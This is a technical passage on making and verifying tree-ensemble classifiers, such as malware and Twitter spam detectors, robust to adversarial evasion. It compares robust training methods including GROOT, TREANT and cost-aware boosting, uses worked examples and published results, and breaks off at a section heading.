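| Knapsack bound for stumps | No | L1, L2 and other finite norms | Rounding makes it loose |
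| Smoothing for stumps | No | L2, with Gaussian noise | Certifies only the smoothed model |

Before using any of them, the defender should check that the verifier's copy of the model matches the original. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani do this by converting a model to the verifier's format, converting it back and comparing the result with the original. Small differences in how a model is evaluated can change its output. For example, when a value equals the threshold, LightGBM sends it to the left, while XGBoost sends it to the right. The order of additions can also change the last digits of a score, so VoTE copies the arithmetic of the libraries it supports.

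For a fixed attacker's box, a defender can then work from the cheapest method to the most expensive:

1. Run a fast attack on every file that the detector classifies correctly, and confirm each evasion on the deployed model. These files need no further work.
2. Compute a bound for the remaining files, by merging or with Veritas. Most of the robust files should get a certificate here.
3. Run an exact solver, with a time limit, on the files that have neither an evasion nor a certificate. For MILP, use the best known evasion as a warm start, even if it lies outside the box.
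4. Report the share of files in each group: misclassified, evaded, certified and unknown.

Two models can be impossible to compare if a report leaves out the unknown files or counts them as failures. VeriGB certified 39.5% of the MNIST images for the model with 100 trees of depth 3, and 15% for the one with trees of depth 10. It found evasions for 60% of the images on the shallow model and 25% on the deep one, and left the remaining 60% undecided on the deep model. The deep model's true share of robust images could be anywhere between 15% and 75%, so it could be either more or less robust than the shallow one.

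## Training trees whose splits withstand perturbation

If a detector has small evasion distances, the defender can retrain it to make evasion harder. Adversarial boosting, which Kantchelian and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, adds modified inputs to the training data but doesn't change the rule for choosing splits. Most later methods do change the rule, so that a split must still be useful after an attacker has moved training points across its threshold. They usually assume an L-infinity attacker, who can change each feature by up to ε.

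### How ordinary training picks fragile thresholds

Ordinary training ignores how close the training points are to a threshold. The effect is easy to see in images of digits, where more than 80% of the pixels are either fully black (0) or fully white (1). *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, by Andriushchenko and Hein, compares the thresholds of ordinary and robust boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s. The ordinary trees often split very close to 0 or 1, so a tiny change in brightness can push a black or white pixel across the threshold. In the trees trained to withstand changes of 0.3, almost all the thresholds fell between 0.3 and 0.7, where changes of that size cannot push a black or white pixel across.

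The same can happen with malware features. Here are ten invented training files, five benign (B) and five malicious (M), with entropy and import counts scaled as in the first section:

| Label | B | B | B | B | B | M | M | M | M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Imports | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

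A common score for a split is its Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are on each side. If a benign and b malicious files go left, and c benign and d malicious files go right, the impurity is

(2/n) · [ ab/(a + b) + cd/(c + d) ]

where n is the total number of files. It is 0 when each side contains only one class, and 0.5 when both sides have the same mix of classes as this balanced training set. Splitting on entropy at 0.82 separates the classes perfectly, for an impurity of 0. Splitting on imports at 0.40 leaves one file of the wrong class on each side, for an impurity of 0.32. Ordinary training therefore chooses entropy.

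If the attacker can move each feature by up to 0.03, which is 0.24 bits of entropy or 6 imports, four files are within reach of the entropy threshold, two from each class. If all four cross it, the left side has three benign and two malicious files, the right side has two and three, and the impurity rises to 0.48, which makes the split almost worthless. No other entropy threshold gets below 0.375 under this attack. The imports threshold is at least 0.20 from every file, so its impurity stays at 0.32 and it becomes the better choice.

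### The robust split as a max-min problem

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general rule for choosing splits:

(j\*, η\*) = argmax over j, η of [ min over x′ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) of S(j, η, {x′ᵢ}) ]

Here j is the feature, η is the threshold, B(xᵢ) is the box of radius ε around training point xᵢ, and S is a score that is higher for better splits, such as the XGBoost gain. The attacker moves the points to make the score as low as possible, and the training algorithm chooses the split with the highest worst-case score. For Gini impurity, where lower is better, the minimum and maximum swap.

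A split tests only one feature, so the attacker's changes to other features don't affect it. For a split on feature j, only files within ε of the threshold can change sides. If there are n such files, the attacker can arrange them in 2ⁿ ways, which is 16 for the four files in the example but more than a million for 20 files. Gini impurity depends only on how many files of each class are on each side, so files of the same class are interchangeable and the example has only nine distinct cases.

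In boosting, every training point has its own derivatives of the loss, so the shortcut doesn't work. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting problem as NP-hard in general, and the algorithm would have to solve it for every candidate threshold on every feature at every node. Every practical method therefore simplifies the problem.

### Testing four arrangements

For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues compute the score for just four arrangements of the points within reach:

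1. Every point stays where it is.
2. All the points go to the right.
3. All the points go to the left.
4. All the points switch sides.

The method then uses the lowest of the four scores. In the example, the impurities are 0, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.48, so the fourth arrangement is the true worst case.

The four arrangements don't always include the worst case. Suppose a threshold has four benign files within reach on its left and four malicious files within reach on its right, with one more benign file farther left and one more malicious file farther right, both out of reach. The attacker can move files so that two of each class are on the left and three of each are on the right, which gives an impurity of 0.5. The four arrangements give 0, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, so the method underestimates the damage. In their work on cost-aware trees, a different group, Yizheng Chen and colleagues, assign the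 points greedily. Their estimate was closer to the true worst case than the earlier method's in 93% of comparisons on average.

For single trees, Hongge Chen and colleagues, who proposed the four arrangements, search more thoroughly. They look for the arrangement in which the share of benign points that go left is closest to the share of malicious points that go left, because a split that divides both classes in the same proportion gives no information about the label. The search passes over the points within reach for every candidate threshold, so the time for one split can grow with the square of the number of points.

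The four-arrangement version needed only a small change to XGBoost. On the task of telling 2s from 6s, it raised the average exact evasion distance r\* from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. For random forests, the distance rose from 0.121 to 0.341. Results on tabular data were weaker. On cod-rna, a biology dataset with eight features, the distance rose from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 88.0%. Some robust models also needed deeper trees to stay accurate. On the digits, making ordinary trees shallower did not work as well as robust training.

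### A closed form for Gini impurity

GROOT, the method that Vos and Verwer (2020) present in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, calculates the worst Gini impurity with a formula. Let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers of benign and malicious files that are certain to go left, and N₀ and N₁ the totals at the node. If the attacker puts y of the benign files within reach on the left, and x of the malicious ones, the impurity is highest when

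(L₀ + y)/N₀ = (L₁ + x)/N₁

Chen and colleagues search for this condition, but GROOT solves it directly. Vos and Verwer prove that the impurity is concave in x and y, so any point on this line is a maximum. GROOT takes the point on the line nearest to the original arrangement, rounds it to whole numbers and, if necessary, moves it back into the range the attacker can reach.

In the example, L₀ = 3, L₁ = 0 and both totals are 5, so the condition becomes the line x = y + 3. The attacker can move only two malicious files, which is just short of what the condition requires. The point on the line nearest to the original arrangement is x = 2.5 and y = −0.5, which GROOT corrects to x = 2 and y = 0, the arrangement with an impurity of 0.48. The calculation takes the same time however many files are within reach, although rounding can make the result slightly too optimistic.

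GROOT also lets the defender choose which classes the attacker can move. If only the malicious files in the example can move, the attacker can bring two of them to the left of the entropy threshold, for an impurity of 0.29. This is lower than the 0.32 for imports, so GROOT splits on entropy instead. A defender who also lets benign files move would give up a useful feature to prevent an attack that nobody has a reason to carry out.

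Another setting, ρ, is the fraction of reachable points that the attacker moves. Vos and Verwer argue that only some malware authors will change their code to evade a particular model, and a lower ρ reduces accuracy on unmodified files by less. A defender who wants certificates should be wary of this setting, because a certificate has to hold for every attacker in the threat model.

Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets, letting the attacker change every feature by up to 0.1. They measured adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the worst allowed change. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, an ordinary tree scored 34.0%, Chen and colleagues' method 84.3% and GROOT 87.4%. GROOT was about 100 times as fast as TREANT, which uses rewriting rules to describe the attacker. The published version (Vos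 and Verwer, 2021) extends GROOT to random forests, which train in seconds to minutes.

### Boosting against an upper bound

Andriushchenko and Hein avoid the 2ⁿ arrangements by changing the order of events. In Chen and colleagues' rule, the attacker moves the points first and the tree then sets the best leaf values for the new arrangement. Every point's move affects the leaf values for all the others, so the attacker has to plan the moves together. Andriushchenko and Hein fix the leaf values first:

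min over f of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( yᵢ · (F(xᵢ + δ) + f(xᵢ + δ)) ) ]

Here F is the existing ensemble, f is the new tree, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and L is a loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label. The worst change to each point is now independent of the changes to the others. This order is also more realistic, since an attacker faces a finished model.

Finding F, the worst score of an ensemble, is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein replace it with the sum of each tree's worst leaf score, the crude bound that verifiers use, so their training algorithm minimises an upper bound on the loss.

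In the three-tree example from the MILP section, the malicious input at (0.50, 0.50) has a score of 3. With the exponential loss e^(−yF), ordinary boosting would give it a weight of e^−3, or about 0.05, when training the next tree, because the model already classifies it confidently. If training instead uses the worst-case score within a radius of 0.10, the leaves add up to −2 and the weight becomes e², or about 7.4. Training the next tree therefore puts much more emphasis on classifying this input correctly under perturbation.

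The bound overstates the danger here, since the true lowest score at this radius is 0.5. Because these trees are stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein can use the exact score instead, which gives a weight of 0.61. In their experiments, stumps trained with the looser bound were about as robust as those trained with the exact loss, and training took about a quarter of the time.

For every feature, the algorithm tries thresholds just outside the range of values that perturbation can give each training point. For each threshold, it finds the leaf values with the lowest total loss, which is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. If several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, it picks the middle of their range. Finally, it prunes the tree so that the bound on the training loss always falls. Training time can grow with the square of the number of training points, so ten times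 as many files could take 100 times as long.

The method left fewer inputs open to evasion than adversarial training or Chen and colleagues' boosted trees on all eight datasets in the main comparison. On images of the digits 2 and 6, with changes of up to 0.3, ordinary trees misclassified or could be made to misclassify 89.6% of test images. That share was 15.1% after adversarial training, 6.9% for Chen and colleagues' trees and 3.8% for the new method. Error on unmodified images was 0.4% for ordinary trees and 0.7% for the new method. On a diabetes dataset, the share open to evasion fell from 55.2% to 35.7%, but error on unmodified inputs rose from 22.7% to 27.3%.

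Training against the crude bound also makes the bound more useful afterwards. On the digits, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable images was 4.1% for the new model, close to the exact 3.8%. For the ordinary trees it was 100%, so it couldn't certify any images.

### Solving for the whole tree

All these methods grow trees greedily, so a split that looks best at one node can lead to a worse tree overall. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) optimise every split and leaf label together to minimise the adversarial 0/1 loss, which counts a training point as an error if the attacker can move it to a leaf with the wrong label. In the ten-file example, the entropy split has four such errors and the imports split has two. Guo and colleagues (2022) also train robust trees with this loss.

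Vos and Verwer write the problem as a MILP or as a maximum satisfiability problem, which asks a solver to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible. The variables choose the feature and threshold at each node and the label of each leaf. For each training point and node, two more variables record whether the attacker can send the point left or right, and both are 1 if the attacker can do either. A constraint counts an error if these variables allow the point through every test on the path to a leaf with the wrong label. The method therefore needs no separate search for attacks.

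Given enough time, the solver returns a tree with the fewest possible robust errors on the training data. It proved its depth-2 tree optimal on six of the eight datasets tested. The greedy methods came close to these optimal scores, so greedy choices seem to do little harm in very shallow trees. The approach is far too slow for a malware detector. Two years later, Vos and Verwer still described trees deeper than 2 as computationally infeasible, even for datasets of only a few hundred samples.

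### Relabelling the leaves

Greedy methods have more trouble with deeper trees. After choosing a split, GROOT takes some of the points an attacker could push across it and sends them to the wrong side, so that later splits train on attacked data. It picks these points at random, and a bad pick for the later splits can give some leaves labels that make the tree easier to evade.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, correct these labels after training and leave the thresholds as they are. The method relies on the fact that two training points with different labels can't both be robust if the attacker can bring them to the same leaf, because that leaf is wrong for one of them. It works in three steps:

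1. Draw a graph that connects every such pair of points.
2. Find the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no connected pairs.
3. Label each leaf to suit the remaining points that can reach it.

Finding such a set is hard in most graphs, but fast algorithms exist for graphs like this one, where every connection runs between a benign and a malicious point. The resulting labels make as many training points robust as the existing splits allow. The running time grows at most as the number of points to the power 2.5, whereas trying every labelling of a tree with 32 leaves would mean checking more than four billion combinations.

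On ten datasets, relabelling raised the average adversarial accuracy of ordinary trees, forests and boosted models. GROOT forests with relabelling performed best on average. On Qsar-bio, a chemistry dataset, relabelling raised a GROOT forest's adversarial accuracy from 64.8% to 78.1%.

### What each method offers

The guarantees in the table concern the training data. None of them is a certificate for a new file.

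| Method | Guarantee | Cost for n training points | Attacker | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arrangements | None | Close to ordinary training | L-infinity, or a separate limit for each feature | Boosted trees, forests |
| Upper-bound boosting | Each new tree lowers a bound on the robust loss | Up to n² | L-infinity | Boosted stumps and trees |
| GROOT | Near the worst case for each split, none for the whole tree | n log n | Separate limits for each feature and direction, for one class or both | Single trees, forests |
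| Optimal robust trees | Fewest robust errors, if the solver finishes | Exponential | Any box | Single shallow trees |
| Relabelling | Best labels for the existing splits | Up to n^2.5 | Any perturbation set | Single trees, forests, boosted trees |

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, July 2025) compares training methods under the same conditions, whereas researchers often test their own method under settings that may favour it. The study used six datasets with at most 10,000 samples each and allowed every method up to 48 hours per dataset for tuning, training and verification. An automatic search looked for settings with high accuracy both with and without an attack. The search could also choose the training radius, but the test radius was the same for every method. Adversarial accuracy was measured exactly with MILP, and each experiment was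 repeated seven times.

The table shows median accuracy without and with an attack, followed by training time, on two security datasets and a small radar dataset:

| Model | MS Malware | Card fraud | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 58% / 41%, 0.6 s | 77% / 10%, 0.3 s | 92% / 83%, 0.2 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 56% / 45%, 1.9 s | 76% / 3%, 2.2 s | 85% / 80%, 0.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 59% / 58%, 3.2 s | 77% / 76%, 2.5 s | 94% / 92%, 0.5 s |
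| Forest, four arrangements | 60% / 57%, 4.1 s | 76% / 73%, 2.2 s | 94% / 88%, 0.3 s |
| Boosted trees, four arrangements | 59% / 46%, 14 s | 74% / 41%, 3.1 s | 91% / 80%, 0.3 s |
| Upper-bound boosting, stumps | 60% / 60%, 442 s | 78% / 78%, 2,823 s | 92% / 90%, 36 s |

The MS Malware dataset describes Windows computers, and the task is to predict which ones will get infected, so despite its name it does not test malware detectors.

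GROOT forests offered the best combination of robustness and speed. Upper-bound boosting was slightly more robust on the two security datasets, but took about 140 times as long to train as GROOT on one and more than 1,100 times as long on the other. Testing four arrangements worked well in forests but much less well in boosted trees, and Gerlach and colleagues could not explain why. TREANT ran out of time on all three larger datasets.

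Tuning an ordinary forest for robustness sometimes worked almost as well as using a robust training method. On census income data, the tuned forest kept 84% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% for the best robust method. Adding random noise to the training data was less reliable. On a credit dataset, it gave the highest accuracy of any method without an attack, 78%, but the lowest under attack, 50%.

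The search has to verify each candidate model as well as train it. GROOT forests and forests trained with four arrangements took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Models trained with upper-bound boosting took about a tenth as long to verify as to train, but this rarely made up for the slow training.

### Choosing a radius

The verification radius should reflect what attackers can do, but the data may not allow a classifier to be accurate at that radius. If two files with different labels lie within 2ε of each other on every feature, the attacker can turn both into the same vector, so no classifier can label both correctly.

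Vos and Verwer use such pairs to calculate the highest adversarial accuracy any model could reach on a dataset. They find the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no file appears twice. Each pair guarantees at least one error under attack. In the ten-file example at a radius of 0.03, the malicious file with an entropy of 0.83 conflicts with the benign one at 0.80, and the benign file at 0.81 conflicts with the malicious one at 0.84, so every classifier makes at least two errors. The imports split makes exactly two, so more complex models can't improve on it at this radius. Below a radius of 0.01, the entropy split makes no errors.

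Gerlach and colleagues choose the radius for testing from the behaviour of an ordinary random forest. Their algorithm looks for the radius at which an attacker can flip about 10% of the forest's correct predictions:

1. Train the forest and guess a radius.
2. Use MILP to check which correctly classified test inputs an attacker can evade at that radius, and store the smallest evasion found for each.
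3. Use the share of successful evasions to make a better guess, and repeat until it is close to 10%.

The resulting radii ranged from 0.00015 for card fraud to 0.06 for credit data. Choosing radii this way allows comparisons of methods across datasets with very different scales, but is a poor way to set a security requirement. A more fragile forest gets a smaller radius and therefore an easier test, regardless of what real attackers can do. The result also depends on the particular forest. In the main comparison, the ordinary forest for card fraud lost 67 percentage points of accuracy at a radius meant to flip about 10% of correct predictions.

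Because the search verifies many inputs repeatedly, Gerlach and colleagues tested whether a smaller forest could be used in place of the full one. They trained forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a steep polynomial, with both depth and the number of trees. On the larger or more complex datasets, the estimated radius shrank as the trees got deeper, but it hardly changed with the number of trees once there were enough. A defender could therefore verify a forest with the full depth but a tenth of the trees, which made the search from 10 to more than 1,000 times as fast.

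The training radius can differ from the verification radius. A defender can train models at several radii, verify them all at one fixed radius and keep the model with the best balance of certified accuracy and detection rate. The files used to choose the model should be separate from the test set.

### The training radius is not a certified radius

Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees on ijcnn1, a dataset with 22 features, at a radius of 0.1. The average exact evasion distance was 0.037, barely above the ordinary model's 0.031. On cod-rna, training at a radius of 0.2 gave an average of 0.054. The robust model for 2s and 6s, trained at 0.3, reached an average of 0.315, but individual images can still have evasion distances below 0.3.

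Training with robust splits doesn't guarantee a robust model, so the defender has to run a verifier on the finished model to learn what it can withstand. A robust split only has to be better than the other available splits. If an attacker can push some points across every useful threshold, the algorithm still picks one of those thresholds. These methods also score each split separately, while an attacker can cross thresholds in many trees at once. On a dataset of forest cover types, with a training radius of 0.2, accuracy rose from 77.5% with 20 trees to 89.4% with 200, but the average perturbation an attack used to evade the model fell from 0.125 to 0.073.

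### Large radii and the majority class

A model that gives every input the same label can't be evaded, and training at a large radius can push a model towards this solution. In the ten-file example, with a single split on entropy at 0.82 and a radius of 0.05, six files are now within reach of the threshold, so only four are robust. If both leaves had the same label, all five files of that class would be robust. Relabelling would therefore give both leaves the same label, making the tree useless as a detector.

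Something very similar happened to the boosted model that Vos and Verwer trained on Qsar-bio. Relabelling raised its adversarial accuracy from 7.8% to 66.3% but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 87.2% to the same 66.3%. Since 66% of the samples belong to the larger class, the model had almost certainly stopped telling the classes apart. The GROOT forest, which reached 78.1% on this dataset, did learn to distinguish them.

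Vos and Verwer also acknowledge that the large radii in their original GROOT experiments left little room to improve on always predicting the majority class. On a sonar dataset at a radius of 0.1, the best robust method had an adversarial accuracy of 50.0%, while always predicting the majority class would have scored 53%.

On the MS Malware and card fraud datasets, upper-bound boosting achieved the same accuracy with and without an attack. Such a result could mean that the model is very robust or that it gives nearly every input the same label. A defender can tell which by comparing the model's accuracy with the share of the larger class, and by measuring how much malware it detects at a fixed false-positive rate.

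### Robustness to other kinds of change

Adversarial boosting against L0 changes made trees less robust under the other three distances. Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees against L-infinity changes, which also made them more robust to L1 and L2 changes. For their model distinguishing 2s from 6s, the average evasion distance became 2.6 times as large for L1 and 4.3 times as large for L2. On ijcnn1, the increases were only 12% and 14%.

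A change with an L1 or L2 size of at most ε can't move any feature by more than ε, so it lies inside the L-infinity box of radius ε. A certificate for the box therefore covers both kinds of change at the same radius. But the guaranteed L1 radius can be small compared with what an attacker could do. Changing 100 features by ε each gives an L1 size of 100ε without leaving the box.

An L-infinity certificate gives no protection against an L0 attacker, who can move a single feature as far as necessary. Chen and colleagues' robust single tree for the radar data had the same average evasion distance, 0.358, for L1, L2 and L-infinity, which is only possible if the closest evasion changes one feature. Training had more than tripled the L-infinity distance, from 0.096, but an attacker free to set one feature to any value could still evade the tree. Malware authors can often set header fields such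 as the timestamp freely, so the defender should let those features move across their whole range during both training and verification.

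## Training against an attacker's costs

Robust training with a single radius treats every feature as equally easy to increase or decrease. Two methods train against the attacker's costs instead. Yizheng Chen and colleagues use a box with separate limits for each feature and direction, while TREANT, by Calzavara and colleagues, uses rewriting rules and a total budget.

### Splitting with a cost box

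The defender first puts each direction of change into a cost category, which determines how far the attacker can raise feature j (h_j) or lower it (l_j). For a threshold η, the uncertain training points, those that the attacker can push across, have values between

η − h_j and η + l_j

Points below the threshold have to rise to cross it, so the limit on raising a feature sets how far the uncertain range extends below the threshold. The limit on lowering the feature sets how far the range extends above it. If the attacker can raise a feature by 0.10 but lower it by only 0.02, a threshold at 0.50 leaves the points between 0.40 and 0.52 uncertain.

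The algorithm tries every feature and threshold, as ordinary training does, but scores each split after a simulated attack:

1. Put the points that can't cross the threshold on their own sides.
2. Take the uncertain points one at a time. Compute the impurity, or another loss, with the point on the left and then on the right, and leave it on the side where the result is worse.
3. Score the split on the final arrangement.

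Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with six training points along one feature, the first four in one class and the last two in the other. A threshold between the fourth and fifth points classifies all six correctly, but the attacker can push both of those points across it, which cuts accuracy to 66.6%. A threshold between the third and fourth points misclassifies the fourth, but the attacker can't push any point across it, so accuracy is 83.3% with or without an attack.

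With Gini impurity, the greedy method picks the second threshold. At the first threshold, it sends the fourth point right and the fifth point left, which raises the impurity from 0 to 0.42, barely below the 0.44 without a split. At the second threshold, the impurity stays at 0.22.

In the earlier example with four benign and four malicious files within reach of the threshold, the greedy method also finds the worst case, which Hongge Chen and colleagues' four arrangements missed. Working from lowest to highest value, it sends all four benign files to the right, then sends one malicious file to the left and leaves the other three on the right. The impurity is 0.5, compared with 0.44 for the worst of the four arrangements.

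The method can still miss the worst-case attack because it places each point without knowing where the later ones will go. This makes a split look safer than it is. On the ijcnn1 dataset, the method found a less damaging attack than the four arrangements did for 8.6% of the 424,825 splits that Chen and colleagues compared.

### Gains without any costs

To test the split search by itself, Chen and colleagues left out the costs and trained against plain L-infinity changes. They used MILP to measure the average evasion distance on 100 test inputs per dataset, and 5,000 for cod-rna. "Four" in the table refers to the four arrangements.

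| Dataset | Boosted: ordinary | Boosted: four | Boosted: greedy | Forest: ordinary | Forest: four | Forest: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.219 | 0.329 | 0.441 | 0.238 | 0.349 | 0.387 |
| cod-rna | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.111 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.061 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.041 | 0.190 | 0.266 |

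For boosted trees, the greedy method's evasion distance averages 1.25 times that of the four arrangements. For forests, Chen and colleagues report an average of 1.7, but the four ratios in their results average only 1.48. The largest ratio, 2.07 on the ijcnn1 dataset, comes from a poor classifier. About 90% of the test inputs belong to one class, and the greedy forest rarely predicts the other. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without ijcnn1, the ratios for forests average 1.28.

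Tuning may explain part of the gain for boosted trees. Chen and colleagues searched for a good training radius for their own method but kept the published radius for the earlier one. On cod-rna, the radius was 0.035 for their method and 0.20 for the earlier one. The greedy model was slightly more accurate, at 89.6% compared with 88.1%, but its false-positive rate was higher, at 7.4% compared with 4.4%.

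### How TREANT grows a tree

TREANT doesn't search through arrangements of the uncertain points. Like Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method, it lets the attacker respond to fixed leaf values. For each threshold, it sorts the training points into those that always go left, those that always go right and those that the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the leaf values y_l and y_r that minimise

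Σ_left ℓ(y_l, y) + Σ_right ℓ(y_r, y) + Σ_either max{ℓ(y_l, y), ℓ(y_r, y)}

where y is a point's true value and ℓ is the loss on that point. If ℓ is convex, so is the sum, and a numerical solver can find the minimum directly.

Calzavara and colleagues give an example with seven points whose true values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Ordinary training puts the first three left of the split and predicts −1 for them and 2 for the rest, with a total squared error of 2. But the attacker can push the third point to the right, which raises the error to 5. TREANT accounts for this move during training and predicts −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right, which reduces the error under attack to 3.7.

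Growing the tree further can undo this gain. Suppose the next split divides the right leaf using a feature that the attacker can't change. It groups the third point with one of the 2s and predicts 1 for that pair and 2 for the others. The tree now predicts 1 for the third point if the attacker pushes it to the right, and −1.5 if the attacker leaves it alone. Because −1.5 is further from the true value of 0, the attacker switches to leaving it alone, and the error under attack rises to 3.75, even though the new split looked like an improvement.

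TREANT prevents this by requiring that the attack it assumed at earlier splits remain one of the most damaging, which Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance. In the example, this requirement forces the new leaf to predict 1.5 instead of 1, and the error under attack falls to 3. Neither the four arrangements nor the greedy method has this safeguard.

TREANT also records how much of the budget the attacker has used to bring each training point to the current node. Later splits on the same path then only have to withstand changes within the remaining budget, a limit that a box can't express. But the budget resets in every tree. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates the attacker of a whole forest and may reduce accuracy on unmodified inputs.

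Yizheng Chen and colleagues object to how much computation rules require. Their objection holds in general, since the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of rules the attacker's budget allows. But Calzavara and colleagues prove that with one rule per feature, checking whether a point can cross a threshold takes constant time. In their tests, TREANT took about three times as long to train as the four arrangements on one dataset and about the same time on another.

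### TREANT's results

Calzavara and colleagues tested TREANT forests on four datasets, each with its own rules. In the credit-card default dataset, for example, one rule lets the attacker lower a bill between 20,000 and 500,000 Taiwan dollars by 4,000 dollars, using 10 units of budget. The table gives the AUC under the strongest attack, with every robust method trained for the same budget.

| Dataset | Features | Adversarial boosting | Four arrangements | TREANT |
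|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 13 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 12 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Credit-card defaults | 24 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Malware | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The malware dataset describes 47,580 programs by whether they import each of 1,000 functions. TREANT only ties with the four arrangements on this dataset, which Calzavara and colleagues attribute to the simple binary features. The attacker was also very weak, because the rules let it add only three imports (cexit, SearchPathW and exit), while a real attacker could add many others. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well TREANT would protect a malware detector.

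The comparison also seems to depend on how the researchers ran the competing method. In the 2019 preprint by Calzavara and colleagues, the four arrangements had an AUC of only 0.61 on the credit data and 0.55 on the wine data at the same budgets.

TREANT gained much of its robustness by relying less on features the attacker could change. On the credit data, it barely used them. On the wine data, it largely ignored sugar and acidity but kept using alcohol content, which was also open to attack but too informative to drop.

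Vos and Verwer (2022) compared robust trees on eight datasets and gave each method 30 minutes to train. Mean accuracy under attack was 38.8% for ordinary trees, 69.2% for TREANT, 72.6% for GROOT and 73.5% for the best exact method. GROOT also accepts separate limits for each feature and direction, so a defender who doesn't need a shared budget has little reason to choose TREANT.

### Ranking features for a Twitter spam detector

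Yizheng Chen and colleagues tested their cost-aware training on a detector for Twitter spam links, which typically pass through a chain of redirects before reaching a page with malware, a scam or a phishing form. The dataset, from earlier research, contained 186,526 malicious and 236,146 benign examples. The researchers used a random 70% (295,870) for training and the remaining 126,802 for testing. They computed 25 features, scaled each from 0 to 1, and ranked the attacker's cost of lowering and raising it.

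| Feature family | Features | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure, such as domains per landing-page server | 8 | Low for 4, medium for 3, high for 1 | Negligible |
| Spread, such as the distance a redirect chain covers | 6 | Low for 3, medium for 2, high for 1 | Negligible |
| Flexibility, such as the number of starting links | 7 | Low | Negligible for 6, high for 1 |
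| User account, such as the number of hashtags | 4 | Negligible | Low for 3, medium for 1 |

The rankings reflect how spammers save money by reusing servers. Lowering the number of domains per landing-page server means renting more servers, and these are expensive because they have to come from bulletproof hosting companies, which tolerate criminal customers. Raising the number of servers per landing page has a high cost for the same reason.

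Benign chains usually stay within one or two countries. Spammers have trouble lowering their chains' distance because they often depend on hacked computers around the world and can't choose where those computers are. Changing the account features mainly risks raising suspicion, because a simple filter can catch an account that posts far more tweets than almost anyone else.

Chen and colleagues trained 19 cost-aware models, M1 to M19, with different limits on how far an attacker can move a feature in each of the four cost categories. For M2, the limit is 12% of the feature's range if the cost is negligible, 6% if it is low and 3% if it is medium, and the attacker can't make high-cost changes. The models fall into four families, each with its own ratios between the limits.

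To measure robustness, a MILP attacker minimised the total weighted change needed to evade each model. Each family has a matching set of weights, in inverse proportion to its limits:

| | Negligible | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1 (M1 to M5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | Not allowed |
| Cost 2 (M6 to M9) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost 3 (M10 to M15) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not allowed |
| Cost 4 (M16 to M19) | 1 | 2 | 2 | Not allowed |

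For comparison, they trained an ordinary XGBoost model and three models, C1 to C3, that used the four arrangements and a plain L-infinity radius of 0.03, 0.05 or 0.10. The next table shows these four and the most informative of the cost-aware models. The "Detection" column gives the share of spam detected when the threshold allows 1% false positives. The other columns use each model's default threshold, and the last four give average evasion costs.

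| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Detection | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 | Cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| C1 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 81.8% | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| C2 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 79.1% | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| C3 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 69.3% | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| M1 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 96.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
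| M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 79.5% | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 91.6% | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| M13 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 77.5% | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |

The paper's main result is that M2 raises the cost of evasion under Cost 1 from the ordinary model's 0.010 to 0.106, a factor of 10.6. A cost of 0.010 is equivalent to moving one negligible-cost feature by 1% of its range. For a feature like the number of countries in a chain, 1% of the range is less than one country, so some of the lowest-cost evasions may not correspond to any real link.

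### Does the tenfold gain hold up?

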